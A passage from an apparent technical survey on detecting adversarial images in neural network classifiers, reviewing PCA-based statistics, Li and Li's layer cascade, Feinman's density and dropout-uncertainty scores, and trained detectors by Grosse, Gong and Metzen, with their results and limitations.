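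Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried to evade their own test. They gave the iterative attack two penalties that grew without limit as an image's score approached one standard deviation above or below the natural average. The search produced no adversarial MNIST digits and failed for 92% of the CIFAR-10 images. This is some evidence that normal-looking coefficients are hard to achieve, but a poor search would also fail, and Carlini and Wagner later succeeded with a different method.

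Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues explained in *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (2017) why an attack might disturb the late components. For a component with a tenth of the usual standard deviation to have the same influence on a linear classifier's weighted sum w · x, its weight must be ten times as large. The shortest change that fools such a classifier runs along w, so it is also ten times as large along that component. They defended the classifier by training it on only the first k components, so that changing the rest had no effect. For a linear classifier on MNIST with k = 80, the distortion needed to fool it on half of the test digits rose from 0.16 to 0.95, while its accuracy fell from 91.5% to 90.6%. A small neural network with k = 40 gained less. The distortion that the Carlini-Wagner attack needed to fool it on 90% of digits rose from 1.5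 to 2.16. Convolutional networks, which are the usual choice for images, hardly benefited. Carlini and Wagner found that even the most robust network trained on only the first components was easier to fool than almost any ordinary convolutional one.

The explanation has held up better than the defence. It also accounts for the size of the difference that Hendrycks and Gimpel measured, because whitening enlarges the change along the weak component by another factor of ten, making it a hundred times as conspicuous. Consistent with this explanation, *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) finds that among linear classifiers that agree equally well with the correct rule, those with their remaining weight on low-variance directions are more vulnerable. Neither argument proves anything about deep networks, where the most damaging direction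 changes from one image to the next.

The two other tests by Hendrycks and Gimpel use the classifier's output. One measures how far the softmax probabilities are from uniform. Adversarial images scored closer to uniform, largely because the attack stopped at a confidence of around 50%, while classifiers are usually more confident about natural images. When Hendrycks and Gimpel required the attack to bring this measure within one standard deviation of its typical value, it still succeeded on 83% of CIFAR-10 images, but the average L2 distortion rose from 0.43 to 1.38. For the other test, they trained a network to compress MNIST digits and reconstruct them with the help of the classifier's logits. The network reconstructed adversarial digits less accurately, and using the reconstruction error to detect them gave an AUC of 0.962.

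A later variant computes the components from a single image, treating its rows as the data, so it needs no collection of training images. In *Principal Component Properties of Adversarial Samples*, Jere, Herbig and colleagues (2020) rebuilt each image from its first k components. They recorded the value of k at which the network's final label became its top prediction, and the probability of that label at that k. They trained simple classifiers on these two numbers, each for one combination of attack and ImageNet network, and tested them on other combinations. The average detection rate was 93.36%. This suggests that several attacks affect the two numbers in similar ways, but the researchers had only 100 adversarial images per combination and reported no attack aimed at the detector.

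### What changes in a fully connected layer

Li and Li first studied the 14th layer of VGG-16, a well-known ImageNet network. This is the network's first fully connected layer, so each of its 4,096 outputs depends on every number from the layer before. They compared the outputs for 50,000 natural images with those for 4,000 adversarial images made by the L-BFGS attack, using the values before the ReLU function sets negative ones to zero.

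The adversarial images varied less than the natural ones along the first 500 to 700 components, where their most extreme values were also smaller, but varied more along the last 1,000 to 1,500. Along those last components, the natural images roughly followed a bell curve, while some adversarial images lay 5 or even 10 standard deviations from the average. In a true bell curve, fewer than one value in a million lies more than 5 standard deviations from the average.

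The leading components are nearly useless for telling whether a single image is adversarial. When Li and Li plotted the first two, the adversarial images fell in the middle of the natural ones. Many natural images fall there too, so the smaller spread of the adversarial images was visible only in the group as a whole.

Adversarial images also had smaller logits. On average, a natural image had about one class with a logit above 20, while only about one adversarial image in a hundred had any such class. Yet the network was more than 90% confident in the wrong labels, because softmax depends only on the gaps between logits. Suppose a natural image gives its top class a logit of 22, ten similar classes 18 each, and the remaining classes far less. The top class gets a probability of about 85%. If an adversarial image gives the target class only 12 but the other 999 classes just 2 each, the target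 gets about 96%, because it leads every other class by 10 rather than 4.

Hendrycks and Gimpel's adversarial images had unusually low confidence, while Li and Li's had high confidence. The two results are compatible because an adversarial image's confidence depends on when the attack stops, so neither pattern holds for adversarial images in general. The size of the logits may be no more reliable, because an attacker can include the logits in the attack's objective.

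The late components looked much more useful. Li and Li built a classifier on them that easily reached 99% accuracy, but set it aside because they had found that these components contribute almost nothing to the network's label. An attacker who knew of the detector could therefore remove the traces of the attack from the late components and keep the wrong label.

Bhagoji and colleagues argue the opposite for pixels. An attacker who avoids the low-variance directions that a classifier relies on has to make a larger change elsewhere, as with Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary. How hard a trace is to erase thus depends on whether the classifier uses the directions in which it appears. Even a very clear trace in directions that the classifier ignores may offer no protection against an attacker who knows which directions those are.

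### One image as many samples

Li and Li had found differences that showed up in large groups of images, but they needed a way to judge a single image. They therefore treated each image as a large group of pixels.

A convolutional layer yields many samples from a single image because it applies the same filters at every location. The layer has K filters, each a small grid of weights, often 3 by 3. It records every filter's response at each location, so each location has K numbers. The first convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 64 filters and produces 224 by 224 locations, so one photograph gives 50,176 samples of 64 numbers each. Neighbouring samples overlap heavily, so they carry much less information than 50,176 independent samples would, but they are enough to estimate a distribution.

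Li and Li summarised that distribution with three kinds of statistics:

- **Normalised principal component coefficients.** They computed principal components from the location samples of natural training images, along with the standard deviation s of each component. For a new image, they projected each sample z onto the components, divided by s, and averaged the absolute values over all n locations: (1/n) · Σ |Wᵀ(z − m)| / s. Here W holds the components and m is the average natural sample. The result is one number per component, and it is low if the image varies less than usual in that direction.
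- **Extremes.** These are the smallest and largest responses of each filter anywhere in the image.
- **Percentiles.** These are the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of each filter's responses.

The statistics come to six numbers per filter, or 384 for the first layer of VGG-16. Li and Li also claimed that an attacker could not follow the gradients of such statistics.

Adversarial images had smaller extreme values than natural ones even in the first layer of AlexNet, an older ImageNet network with five convolutional layers. Li and Li suggested that the attack weakens the strongest signals of the original image, so they tried to undo attacks with a slight blur.

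### The cascade

The detector was a cascade, a series of classifiers that each settle the easy cases and pass the rest on, rather than one classifier given all the statistics from all the layers. Viola and Jones had made this design famous in face detection. Here the easy cases were natural images. In early experiments with VGG, the first convolutional layer alone was enough to clear more than 80% of natural images without clearing any adversarial ones.

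Training works as follows:

1. Start with a large pool of natural images and a fixed set of adversarial ones. Li and Li used 45,000 and 2,000.
2. Draw as many natural images from the pool as there are adversarial ones, and train a linear support vector machine to separate the two groups using statistics from the first convolutional layer.
3. Set its threshold so that it still passes on nearly all adversarial images, 97% for AlexNet and 98% for VGG-16.
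4. Apply it to the whole pool and remove the natural images that it clears.
5. Add the statistics of the next layer to those already collected, and train the next classifier on what remains. Continue until the layers or the natural images run out.

A new image goes through the same stages. The cascade accepts it as natural if any stage clears it and flags it otherwise.

The overall rates are products of the rates at each stage, counted among the images that reach it. If stage i flags a share fᵢ of natural images and a share tᵢ of adversarial ones, then

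F = f₁ · f₂ · … · f_K and T = t₁ · t₂ · … · t_K

where K is now the number of stages. Suppose that each stage clears half of the natural images it receives. After five stages only 3% of natural images remain, and after nine only 0.2%. But adversarial images leak out at every stage as well. With five stages that each keep 97% of them, the cascade flags 86%, and with nine stages that each keep 98%, it flags 83%. A longer cascade can therefore reduce false alarms a great deal, at the price of missing more attacks.

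### How well the cascade worked

Li and Li first trained separate classifiers on the statistics of one layer at a time. These are their accuracies in telling natural images from L-BFGS ones, with layers numbered from 2 as in the paper:

| Layer | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.5% | 72.1% |
| 3 | 67.3% | 84.1% |
| 4 | 70.9% | 80.3% |
| 5 | 74.9% | 81.4% |
| 6 | 78.95% | 74.3% |
| 7 | – | 73.9% |
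| 8 | – | 74.2% |
| 9 | – | 71.2% |
| 10 | – | 74.3% |

In AlexNet the deeper layers were more useful for detecting adversarial images, but in VGG-16 the best layer was near the start, so no particular depth seems to be best across networks.

The accuracies are hard to interpret because the preprint and the conference version report the same figures but describe different test sets. The preprint describes 2,000 natural and 2,000 adversarial images, on which guessing would score 50%. The conference version describes 5,000 natural and 2,000 adversarial images, on which a detector that called everything natural would score 71.4%, more than any of the first three AlexNet layers. The figures more likely come from the balanced set, but even then they are hard to reconcile with the early VGG experiments. If a layer can identify 80% of natural images without mistaking any adversarial image for a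 natural one, a detector using it could reach at least 90% accuracy on a balanced test, yet no single layer exceeded 84.1%.

Combining the layers improved detection. Averaged over 20 random trials, the cascade's accuracy on AlexNet was 83.4%, with an AUC of 0.907. Its accuracy was higher on VGG-16, at 90.7%, which Li and Li attributed to that network's larger number of layers.

These are good results for such simple statistics. But if the AlexNet scores followed two bell curves of equal width, the cascade would detect only about 32% of adversarial images at a false positive rate of 1%.

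For comparison, Li and Li tested OpenMax, which *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) introduced to reject images of classes absent from a network's training data. For each class, OpenMax averages the logits of the correctly classified training images. It then fits a Weibull distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to the largest distances between those images' logits and the class average. If a new image's logits lie unusually far from the average of its predicted class, OpenMax moves some of that class's score to an extra "unknown" class.

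Bendale and Boult expected OpenMax to catch some adversarial images. In their example, an image of a hammerhead shark was altered so that the network would classify it as a scuba diver. OpenMax rejected it because its logits for the other classes didn't match those that a scuba diver normally produces. They expected to miss a hammerhead altered to pass as a great white shark, because the two classes have similar logits. They did not systematically test adversarial images, since the result would depend mostly on which pairs of classes they chose.

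The cascade beat OpenMax on AlexNet by more than 9 percentage points in AUC and 11 in accuracy, which is fair evidence that the inner layers contain information missing from the logits. But the comparison was unequal, because the cascade had trained on 2,000 adversarial images from the same attack, whereas OpenMax models only natural images.

To check whether the cascade worked beyond the attack it was trained on, Li and Li applied the AlexNet version, without retraining, to 5,000 images made by a very different method, the artificial evolution described in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014). The evolution program repeatedly picks an image, mutates it at random, and keeps the result if the network is more confident than before that it shows some class. One version mutates individual pixels and produces images like television static. Another mutates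 a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position, and produces regular patterns. The classifiers tested in that paper often labelled such images with more than 99% confidence, although people would not recognise the objects in them.

The cascade separated these evolved images from natural ones with an accuracy of 97.3% and an AUC of 0.982. Single layers did about as well, with accuracies of 93.45%, 98.3% and 97.9% for layers 2, 3 and 4.

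This is weaker evidence of generalisation than it appears. Evolved images are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, because they are not made by slightly changing a natural image, and a person could pick them out at a glance. Li and Li attributed the result to how unnatural the images look. The statistics of the evolved images differed from those of natural images far more than the statistics of the L-BFGS images did. They ran the test only on AlexNet, because the evolved images did not fool VGG-16.

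An attack such as DeepFool, which makes very small changes to natural photographs, is a more relevant test. Li and Li put their experiments with DeepFool and with ResNet, a deeper kind of network, in a supplement to the conference paper. The results in the paper itself do not settle whether a cascade trained on one such attack would catch another.

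## Can density and uncertainty estimates expose a single adversarial input?

Li and Li described each image with hundreds of statistics from many layers, while Feinman and colleagues tried using only two. The first measures how close an image lies to the training images of its predicted class. The second measures how much the network's prediction varies when random parts of it are switched off.

### Where an adversarial input can lie

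Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a cat so that the network labels it a dog. If the altered picture lies off the manifold of natural images, as Feinman and colleagues assumed, there are three possibilities:

1. It lies far from the natural dog images. The attack has crossed the boundary between the classes without coming anywhere near the dogs.
2. It lies close to the dog images and far from the boundary. This can happen if the surface on which the dog images lie curves around an empty pocket and the altered picture sits inside.
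3. It lies close to the dog images and close to the boundary.

Distance alone cannot expose a picture close to the dogs, so Feinman and colleagues also used the network's uncertainty, which should be high near a boundary. A picture in a pocket is the hardest to catch because it can be close to the dogs without being near any boundary.

### Density in the last hidden layer

They measured distance in the last hidden layer, just before the logits, because earlier research suggested that deep layers flatten out the curved surfaces on which the classes lie. Write φ(x) for that layer's activations, t for the predicted class and Xₜ for the training images of that class. Kernel density estimation places a small bump on each training image and averages the heights of all the bumps at the new image:

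K(x) = (1/|Xₜ|) · Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²)

The sum runs over the images xᵢ in Xₜ, and the bandwidth σ sets the width of the bumps. A low K(x) is suspicious.

Suppose the predicted class has only two training images and σ is 1. A natural image at distances 1 and 2 from them scores (e⁻¹ + e⁻⁴)/2, or about 0.19. An adversarial image at distances 3 and 4 scores about 0.00006, roughly 3,000 times less. With σ = 10, the bumps are so wide that the two images score 0.98 and 0.88. With σ = 0.1, both scores are nearly zero and their logarithms depend almost entirely on the nearest training image, so a natural image that falls in a gap between training images looks suspicious too.

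The best bandwidth varies between networks. The code that Feinman and colleagues released, *detecting adversarial samples*, uses 1.20 for MNIST and 0.26 for CIFAR-10. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) retested the method in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* and also chose 0.26 for CIFAR-10, but 3.79 for their MNIST network.

Comparing an input only with training images of its predicted class makes the score more sensitive. If the network classifies an altered image of a cat as a dog, but the image's activations still resemble those of other cats, the image would look normal compared with the whole training set but not compared with the training images of dogs.

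Feinman and colleagues tracked a few MNIST digits through the basic iterative method, which attacks an image in many small steps. With each step, the density for the correct class fell and the density for the wrong class rose. The two usually crossed near the step at which the label changed, so how suspicious an adversarial image looks depends partly on where the attack stops.

### Disagreement under dropout

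Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of a layer's units at each step, often half of them, so that the network cannot rely on any single unit. After training, engineers normally leave all the units on. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) showed that training with dropout amounts to approximate Bayesian inference. A Bayesian model keeps many sets of weights that fit the training data, and its uncertainty about an input is high when those sets give different outputs. Running a network repeatedly on the same input with dropout still on gives a rough sample of these outputs.

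Feinman and colleagues ran each image through the network T = 50 times with dropout on. If ŷₜ is now the list of class probabilities from pass t and ȳ is the average of these lists, the uncertainty score is

U(x) = (1/T) · Σ ŷₜ · ŷₜ − ȳ · ȳ

This is the average of the squares minus the square of the average, so it equals the variance of each class's probability, summed over the classes.

With two classes and four passes, if a natural image gets probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.99 and 0.98 for its predicted class, U is 0.0001. If an adversarial image gets 0.9, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.4, U is 0.13. A smudged digit that gets exactly 0.5 in every pass is ambiguous, but its U is zero because the probabilities don't vary between passes.

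Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, explained why this variance is a sensible choice. It approximates the mutual information, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, so the subtraction removes the ambiguity on which all passes agree. On photographs of cats and dogs, mutual information had an AUC of 0.728 against the basic iterative method with pixel changes of up to 5, presumably on the 0 to 255 scale, while the entropy of the average prediction had an AUC of 0.071. An AUC that far below 0.5 means that the average prediction was nearly always less spread out for adversarial photographs than for natural ones. Against the fast gradient method, even mutual information did little better than guessing, with an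 AUC of 0.557.

Smith and Gal also mapped the uncertainty of an MNIST network and found holes, regions where the network confidently classified nonsense images as digits. They suggested that dropout only samples variations of one trained network and misses very different networks that fit the data equally well. Combining several networks trained from different starting points removed some of the holes.

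Recent detectors still use uncertainty. *USAD* (2026) uses it to detect adversarial inputs, and *Logit Disagreement* (2025) uses disagreement about the largest logit to spot inputs unlike the training data. But *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) reports that small changes to an input can greatly shift a Bayesian network's uncertainty.

### The experiments

Feinman and colleagues tested their scores on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of colour photographs of house-number digits. Their networks correctly labelled 98.7%, 82.6% and 92.2% of natural test images, respectively, and the researchers attacked only the correctly labelled images.

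They used the fast gradient sign method, the saliency-map attack and the L0 form of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which changes few pixels. They also ran two versions of the basic iterative method. One stops as soon as the label changes, so the image ends up just across the decision boundary. The other always takes the full number of steps, which is 50 in the released code. On CIFAR-10, each step changes a pixel value by 0.005 and the total change cannot exceed 0.05. A pixel can therefore reach its limit after ten steps, and the many steps that follow make the wrong label more secure.

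Each adversarial image had a noisy control, made by changing an image randomly by about the same amount. The control used random noise with the same average L2 length for attacks that alter every pixel a little, and changed the same number of random pixels for attacks that alter a few pixels heavily. The detector had to accept both the natural and the noisy images, so it could not succeed merely by detecting that an image had been disturbed. Many detector papers of the time lacked such a control.

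To combine the scores, they standardised both and fitted a logistic regression:

P(adversarial) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b · log K + c · U)))

Fitting the numbers a, b and c requires adversarial examples. Feinman and colleagues described their method as oblivious to the attack algorithm, but that is true only of the two scores, not of the way they combined them. These are the AUCs of the combined detector:

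| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 0.906 | 0.722 | 0.890 |
| Basic iterative, stopped at the boundary | 0.972 | 0.811 | 0.821 |
| Basic iterative, run beyond it | 0.821 | 0.954 | 0.999 |
| Saliency map | 0.981 | 0.915 | 0.913 |
| Carlini-Wagner (L0) | 0.979 | 0.922 | 0.928 |
| All attacks together | 0.926 | 0.855 | 0.902 |

The released script fits the regression and computes the AUC on the same images. This probably inflates the AUC only slightly, because the regression has just three parameters. None of the attacks was designed to evade the detector, and Carlini and Wagner later built attacks that evaded both scores.

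These are strong results for a detector that uses only two numbers per image, but it would still miss many adversarial images. If the scores of normal and adversarial images followed bell curves of equal width, the overall AUCs would correspond to catching about 39% of adversarial images on MNIST, 20% on CIFAR-10 and 31% on SVHN at a false positive rate of 1%. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh et al., 2021) measured the rates directly, using other networks and a wider range of attacks, and refitted the detector for each attack. On average, the detector caught 53% of adversarial images on MNIST with 2.3% false positives, 46% on CIFAR-10 with 3.9%, and 49% on SVHN with 8.6%.

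The detection rates behind those averages varied widely. On CIFAR-10 the detector caught 99.6% of images from the basic iterative method with changes of up to 16 on the 0 to 255 scale. It caught only 0.08% of fast-gradient-sign images with changes of 32 and flagged 0.04% of natural ones, so it had in effect learned to classify nearly all of these images as natural.

The two scores also overlap more than the three cases suggest. Ma and colleagues tested them separately and together on all three datasets, and combining them never raised the AUC by more than about 0.04 over the better score alone.

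### When running an attack further lowers uncertainty

Feinman and colleagues also reported how often an attack moved each score in the expected direction, comparing every adversarial image with the natural image it came from:

| Attack | MNIST: uncertainty rose | MNIST: density fell | CIFAR-10: uncertainty rose | CIFAR-10: density fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 92.2% | 95.6% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
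| Basic iterative, stopped at the boundary | 99.2% | 98.0% | 83.4% | 76.4% |
| Basic iterative, run beyond it | 60.7% | 90.5% | 4.0% | 98.8% |
| Saliency map | 98.7% | 98.5% | 93.5% | 91.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner (L0) | 98.5% | 98.4% | 92.9% | 92.4% |

When the basic iterative method ran well past the decision boundary on CIFAR-10, the network's uncertainty rose in only 4.0% of cases, yet density fell in 98.8%.

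A toy network shows how both can happen. Suppose its last hidden layer outputs a single number h, which is −1 for every training image of a cat and 1 for every training image of a dog. The network gives "dog" a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−4h)), dropout shifts h up or down by 0.5 from one pass to the next, and σ is 1.

| Image | h | Density for the predicted class | Probability of the predicted class across passes |
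|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered cat | −1 | 1 | 88% to 99.8% |
| Attack stopped just past the boundary | 0.1 | 0.44 | 17% to 92% |
| Attack run far past it | 3 | 0.02 | 99.995% to 99.9999% |

The network's confidence keeps growing as h increases, although there are no dogs beyond 1. Far past the boundary, dropout can't change the label or noticeably change the probability, so the altered cat gets a lower uncertainty score than the original even though it lies far from every training image. Ma and colleagues gave much the same explanation for the low uncertainty. The variance is also limited mathematically. If a class has an average probability of m, the variance of its probability cannot exceed m(1 − m), which is 0.25 at m = 0.5 but only 0.001 at m = 0.999. An attacker who makes the network confident enough in the wrong label will therefore get a low uncertainty score, even without knowing about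 dropout.

Adversarial images therefore differ sharply from natural ones in dropout uncertainty, but whether their uncertainty is higher or lower depends on the attack. When Ma and colleagues fitted a detector to the dropout score alone, using CIFAR-10 images from the run-beyond attack, it detected that attack with an AUC of 0.973. When they fitted it to fast-gradient images instead, the AUC on the run-beyond attack was 0.027. The second detector treated high uncertainty as a sign of an attack, so it almost always rated a run-beyond image as safer than a natural one. The density score transferred much better, with an AUC of 0.897 after the same change of training attack.

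Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, found a similar reversal in other networks with a detector that combined density and a simpler measure of confidence, the largest softmax probability. For one CIFAR-10 network, the detector's AUC against the basic iterative method was 0.968 after training on that attack and 0.031 after training on the fast gradient sign method. For the same kind of network on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the AUC dropped only from 0.897 to 0.669, so the reversal can happen but does not always.

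### Comparing an image with its own original

Feinman and colleagues took the high percentages in their table as a sign that both scores are reliable indicators, but those percentages come from comparing each adversarial image with its own original. A deployed detector can't make that comparison because it receives only a single image. It has to compare the image's score with those of other natural images, which vary a lot for reasons unrelated to any attack. For example, an oddly drawn 7 may have a low density even if no one has altered it.

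Suppose that the uncertainty of natural images follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that an attack raises the uncertainty of every image by 0.1. Every adversarial image then has a higher uncertainty than its original, so the paired comparison gives 100%. But the AUC is about 0.53, and a detector with a false positive rate of 1% catches 1.3% of the adversarial images.

The gap was usually much smaller in the actual experiments. For the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, each score moved in the expected direction for about 92 or 93% of images, and the combined AUC was 0.922. The run-beyond attack on MNIST gives more reason for caution, since density fell for 90.5% of images but the AUC was only 0.821, even with both scores. Carlini and Wagner later found that their own attack usually raised density on CIFAR-10, but this evidence against the method calls for the same caution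 because they too compared each adversarial image with its original.

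## Can a network be trained to recognise adversarial inputs?

Feinman and colleagues chose their two scores by reasoning about where adversarial inputs should lie. A defender can instead collect many natural and adversarial images and train a network to tell them apart. Three groups tried this in early 2017. Grosse and colleagues added a class for adversarial inputs to the classifier itself. Gong, Wang and Ku (2017), in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, trained a separate network on the images. Metzen and colleagues attached a small detector to the classifier's inner layers.

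### An extra class

An ordinary MNIST classifier has ten outputs, one per digit. Grosse and colleagues added an eleventh, the outlier class. They trained an ordinary network and attacked it to get adversarial versions of the training images. Then they trained a new network on batches that were two-thirds natural and one-third adversarial. The natural images kept their labels, and every adversarial image got the outlier label, whichever attack had produced it.

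They then attacked the new network using test images. An altered digit now has three possible outcomes, and only a wrong digit label helps the attacker.

| Attack on the new network | Flagged as outlier | Labelled correctly | Given a wrong digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, ε = 0.2 | 99.78% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| Fast gradient sign, ε = 0.3 | 99.93% | 0.01% | 0.06% |
| Saliency map, up to 80 pixels | 83.76% | 0.02% | 16.22% |

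Accuracy on natural digits fell slightly, from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%, and the network flagged about 0.5% of natural digits as outliers.

The fast gradient figures are less impressive than they look, because that attack raises the loss for the correct digit regardless of which other class gains. If the network has an outlier class, a step away from the correct digit can lead into it. The saliency-map attack was a fairer test, because the researchers always aimed for the most likely wrong digit and never for the outlier class. About one in six of these attacks succeeded.

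Results on the other datasets were mixed. On the Android apps of DREBIN, the fast gradient sign method succeeded about 92% of the time before and after retraining. The saliency-map attack still succeeded, but it had to change an average of 5.8 features per app instead of 2.3. On the MicroRNA data, adding the outlier class cut the success rate of the fast gradient attack at its largest changes from about 96% to 0.7% for a small neural network, but only to 87.2% for logistic regression. Grosse and colleagues attributed the weaker result to the limited capacity of logistic regression, which can only separate classes with flat boundaries.

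They also tested attackers who build a substitute network and transfer examples from it. On DREBIN, only 0.8% of the examples made on an ordinary substitute fooled the defended network. The rate rose to 35.8% when the substitute had its own outlier class, so just knowing what kind of defence to copy made an attacker far more successful.

### A separate classifier for images

Gong and colleagues trained a second network to detect adversarial images and left the original classifier unchanged. They attacked the classifier to generate adversarial images, labelled natural images 0 and adversarial images 1, and trained the detector on both. Such a detector can screen images for any classifier, because its only input is the image. Against the fast gradient sign method and a targeted version of it, the detector flagged practically every adversarial image on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and it accepted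 at least 99% of natural images.

These adversarial images include failed attacks. On SVHN the original classifier still labelled 24.5% of the altered images correctly, yet the detector flagged practically all of them. It had learned to recognise the traces this kind of attack leaves in an image, whether or not the attack succeeds, which is useful as long as attackers leave the same traces. The experiment had no random-noise control like the one Feinman and colleagues used, so it does not show whether the detector would flag harmless noise of the same size.

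Gong and colleagues then tried to fool the detector itself. It still flagged all the adversarial images after they altered them a second time, and it flagged nearly all the natural images they altered in the same way. They took the first result as evidence that the detector was robust and saw no problem with the second, since the aim was to block adversarial images.

Together, the two results suggest a less encouraging explanation, that the second attack may have just added more of the noise the detector had learned to flag. If so, the test is weak evidence of how the detector would perform against an attacker who reshapes the noise instead of adding to it. Carlini and Wagner later evaded this detector with a stronger attack.

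### A detector inside the network

Metzen and colleagues trained their detector on activations. They trained a classifier in the usual way and made one adversarial version of each training image. They then froze the classifier's weights, so that its labels could not change, and attached a small convolutional network to one of its layers. This subnetwork estimates the probability that the input is adversarial.

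For CIFAR-10, the researchers used a 32-layer ResNet that labelled 91.3% of natural test images correctly. It has an initial convolutional layer followed by three groups of five residual blocks, short stacks of layers that add their output to their input. They tried attaching the detector at five different points.

| Attachment point | What the detector reads | Numbers per image |
|---|---|---|
| AD(0) | The image, 32 × 32 pixels in 3 colours | 3,072 |
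| AD(1) | Output of the first layer, 32 × 32 locations, 16 filters | 16,384 |
| AD(2) | Output of the first group of blocks, 32 × 32 locations, 16 filters | 16,384 |
| AD(3) | Output of the second group, 16 × 16 locations, 32 filters | 8,192 |
| AD(4) | Output of the third group, 8 × 8 locations, 64 filters | 4,096 |

AD(2) worked best against the fast gradient sign method and the basic iterative method. The researchers suggest this is because the network has extracted fairly abstract features by this point but still keeps the image's full resolution. Later layers merge neighbouring locations, which could blur a fine pattern of changes. The detector also averages its evidence over all locations at the end, so it can combine many faint local traces, much as Li and Li did with their hand-picked statistics.

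AD(4) worked best on images made with DeepFool, which stops just past the nearest class boundary. Perhaps the clearest sign of such an image is its position between two classes, which is easiest to detect near the network's output, but the experiment did not test this.

The test set had equal numbers of natural and adversarial images, so guessing would give 50% detection accuracy. The attacks changed each pixel value by at most 1 to 4 steps out of 255, or used L2 limits of 20 to 80 on the same scale. The detector's accuracy exceeded 80% for every attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and 90% for every attack that pushed it below 10%. DeepFool was among the hardest to detect and the fast gradient sign method among the easiest.

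These results are striking for changes that nobody can see, but they fall well short of what a working system needs. If a detector with 90% accuracy is wrong equally often on natural and adversarial images, it flags one natural image in ten, so false alarms would far outnumber correct ones wherever attacks are rare.

Metzen and colleagues also checked that the method did not depend on small images or on ResNets. They picked ten ImageNet classes at random and attached a detector to VGG-16 after its fourth pooling layer. Accuracy was 85% or more for every attack except an L2 version of the basic iterative method, where the detector trained on that attack did no better than guessing. That attack limited the L2 norm of the perturbation to 400, which is roughly one step out of 255 per pixel value.

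A detector trained on the same attack with a limit of 1,200 reached 78% accuracy on the images with a limit of 400. The weaker images therefore contained a detectable trace, but a detector trained directly on them had not learned to recognise it.

### Which attacks carry over to which

All three groups tested whether a detector trained on one attack recognises another, and the most striking result came from changing only the attack's strength. Gong and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 detector on fast gradient images with ε = 0.03 on the 0 to 1 scale. It flagged 99.97% of new images made with the same ε and 100% of those made with ε = 0.1 or 0.3, but only 0.3% of those made with ε = 0.01.

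A hypothetical example shows how a detector trained on strong attacks can miss weaker ones. In a patch of sky where every pixel has the value 0.50, an attack with ε = 0.03 changes the values to 0.47 and 0.53, so neighbouring pixels can differ by 0.06. With ε = 0.01 they differ by at most 0.02. A detector that flags differences above 0.04 catches all the images with ε of 0.03 or more but misses those with ε = 0.01. Training doesn't push the threshold lower because the training images include no weaker attacks. If the detector were trained on images with ε = 0.01 instead, it would need a threshold below 0.02 and would catch the stronger attacks as well.

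Metzen and colleagues found this pattern too. Detectors trained on small changes usually recognised large ones, while those trained on large changes mostly did badly on small ones, apart from the ImageNet exception above. A defender should therefore train on the smallest changes that still fool the classifier, although these are the hardest to learn from.

Detectors showed similar asymmetries when tested on a different attack from the one they were trained on. On MNIST, a network that Grosse and colleagues trained on saliency-map examples flagged 96.6% of fast gradient images with ε = 0.275. A network trained on fast gradient images flagged only 9.63% of saliency-map examples and classified the rest as a wrong digit. Gong and colleagues' detectors failed on whichever of these two attacks they had not been trained on, but a detector trained on both was more than 99% accurate on each.

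The ten-class ImageNet experiment gives the fullest comparison. Each row of the table shows a detector trained on one attack, and the columns give its accuracy on each of the five attacks.

| Trained on | Fast gradient | Iterative, L∞ | Iterative, L2 | DeepFool, L2 | DeepFool, L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient | 89% | 84% | 66% | 61% | 80% |
| Iterative, L∞ | 88% | 87% | 74% | 66% | 83% |
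| Iterative, L2 | 63% | 61% | 90% | 78% | 69% |
| DeepFool, L2 | 84% | 81% | 88% | 85% | 83% |
| DeepFool, L∞ | 89% | 89% | 87% | 81% | 91% |

Metzen and colleagues concluded that detectors generalise best between similar attacks and from stronger attacks to weaker ones. Consistent with this, the detector trained on the L∞ form of DeepFool did as well on fast gradient images as the detector trained on those images.

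The rule has exceptions. On CIFAR-10, detectors trained on DeepFool did not generalise to the other attacks, while detectors trained on the basic iterative method did fairly well on DeepFool. The L2 and L∞ versions of an attack were also nearly interchangeable for the detector there, but on ImageNet a detector trained on the L2 iterative method scored only 61% on the L∞ version. The two experiments used different networks, images and detector attachment points, so it's hard to say which of these caused the difference, and a defender can't safely predict from one network which attacks a detector will miss on another.

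### An attack on the classifier and the detector together

So far the attacker has known nothing of Metzen and colleagues' detector. They also tested what they called a dynamic adversary, who has the gradients of both networks and extends the basic iterative method to use them:

xₙ₊₁ = Clip(xₙ + α · [(1 − σ) · sign(∇ₓ J_cls(xₙ, y)) + σ · sign(∇ₓ J_det(xₙ, 1))])

J_cls is the classifier's loss for the correct label y. J_det is the detector's loss when the right answer is "adversarial", so raising it makes the detector less likely to flag the image. The number σ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of each step goes towards fooling the detector. At σ = 0 this is the ordinary attack on the classifier.

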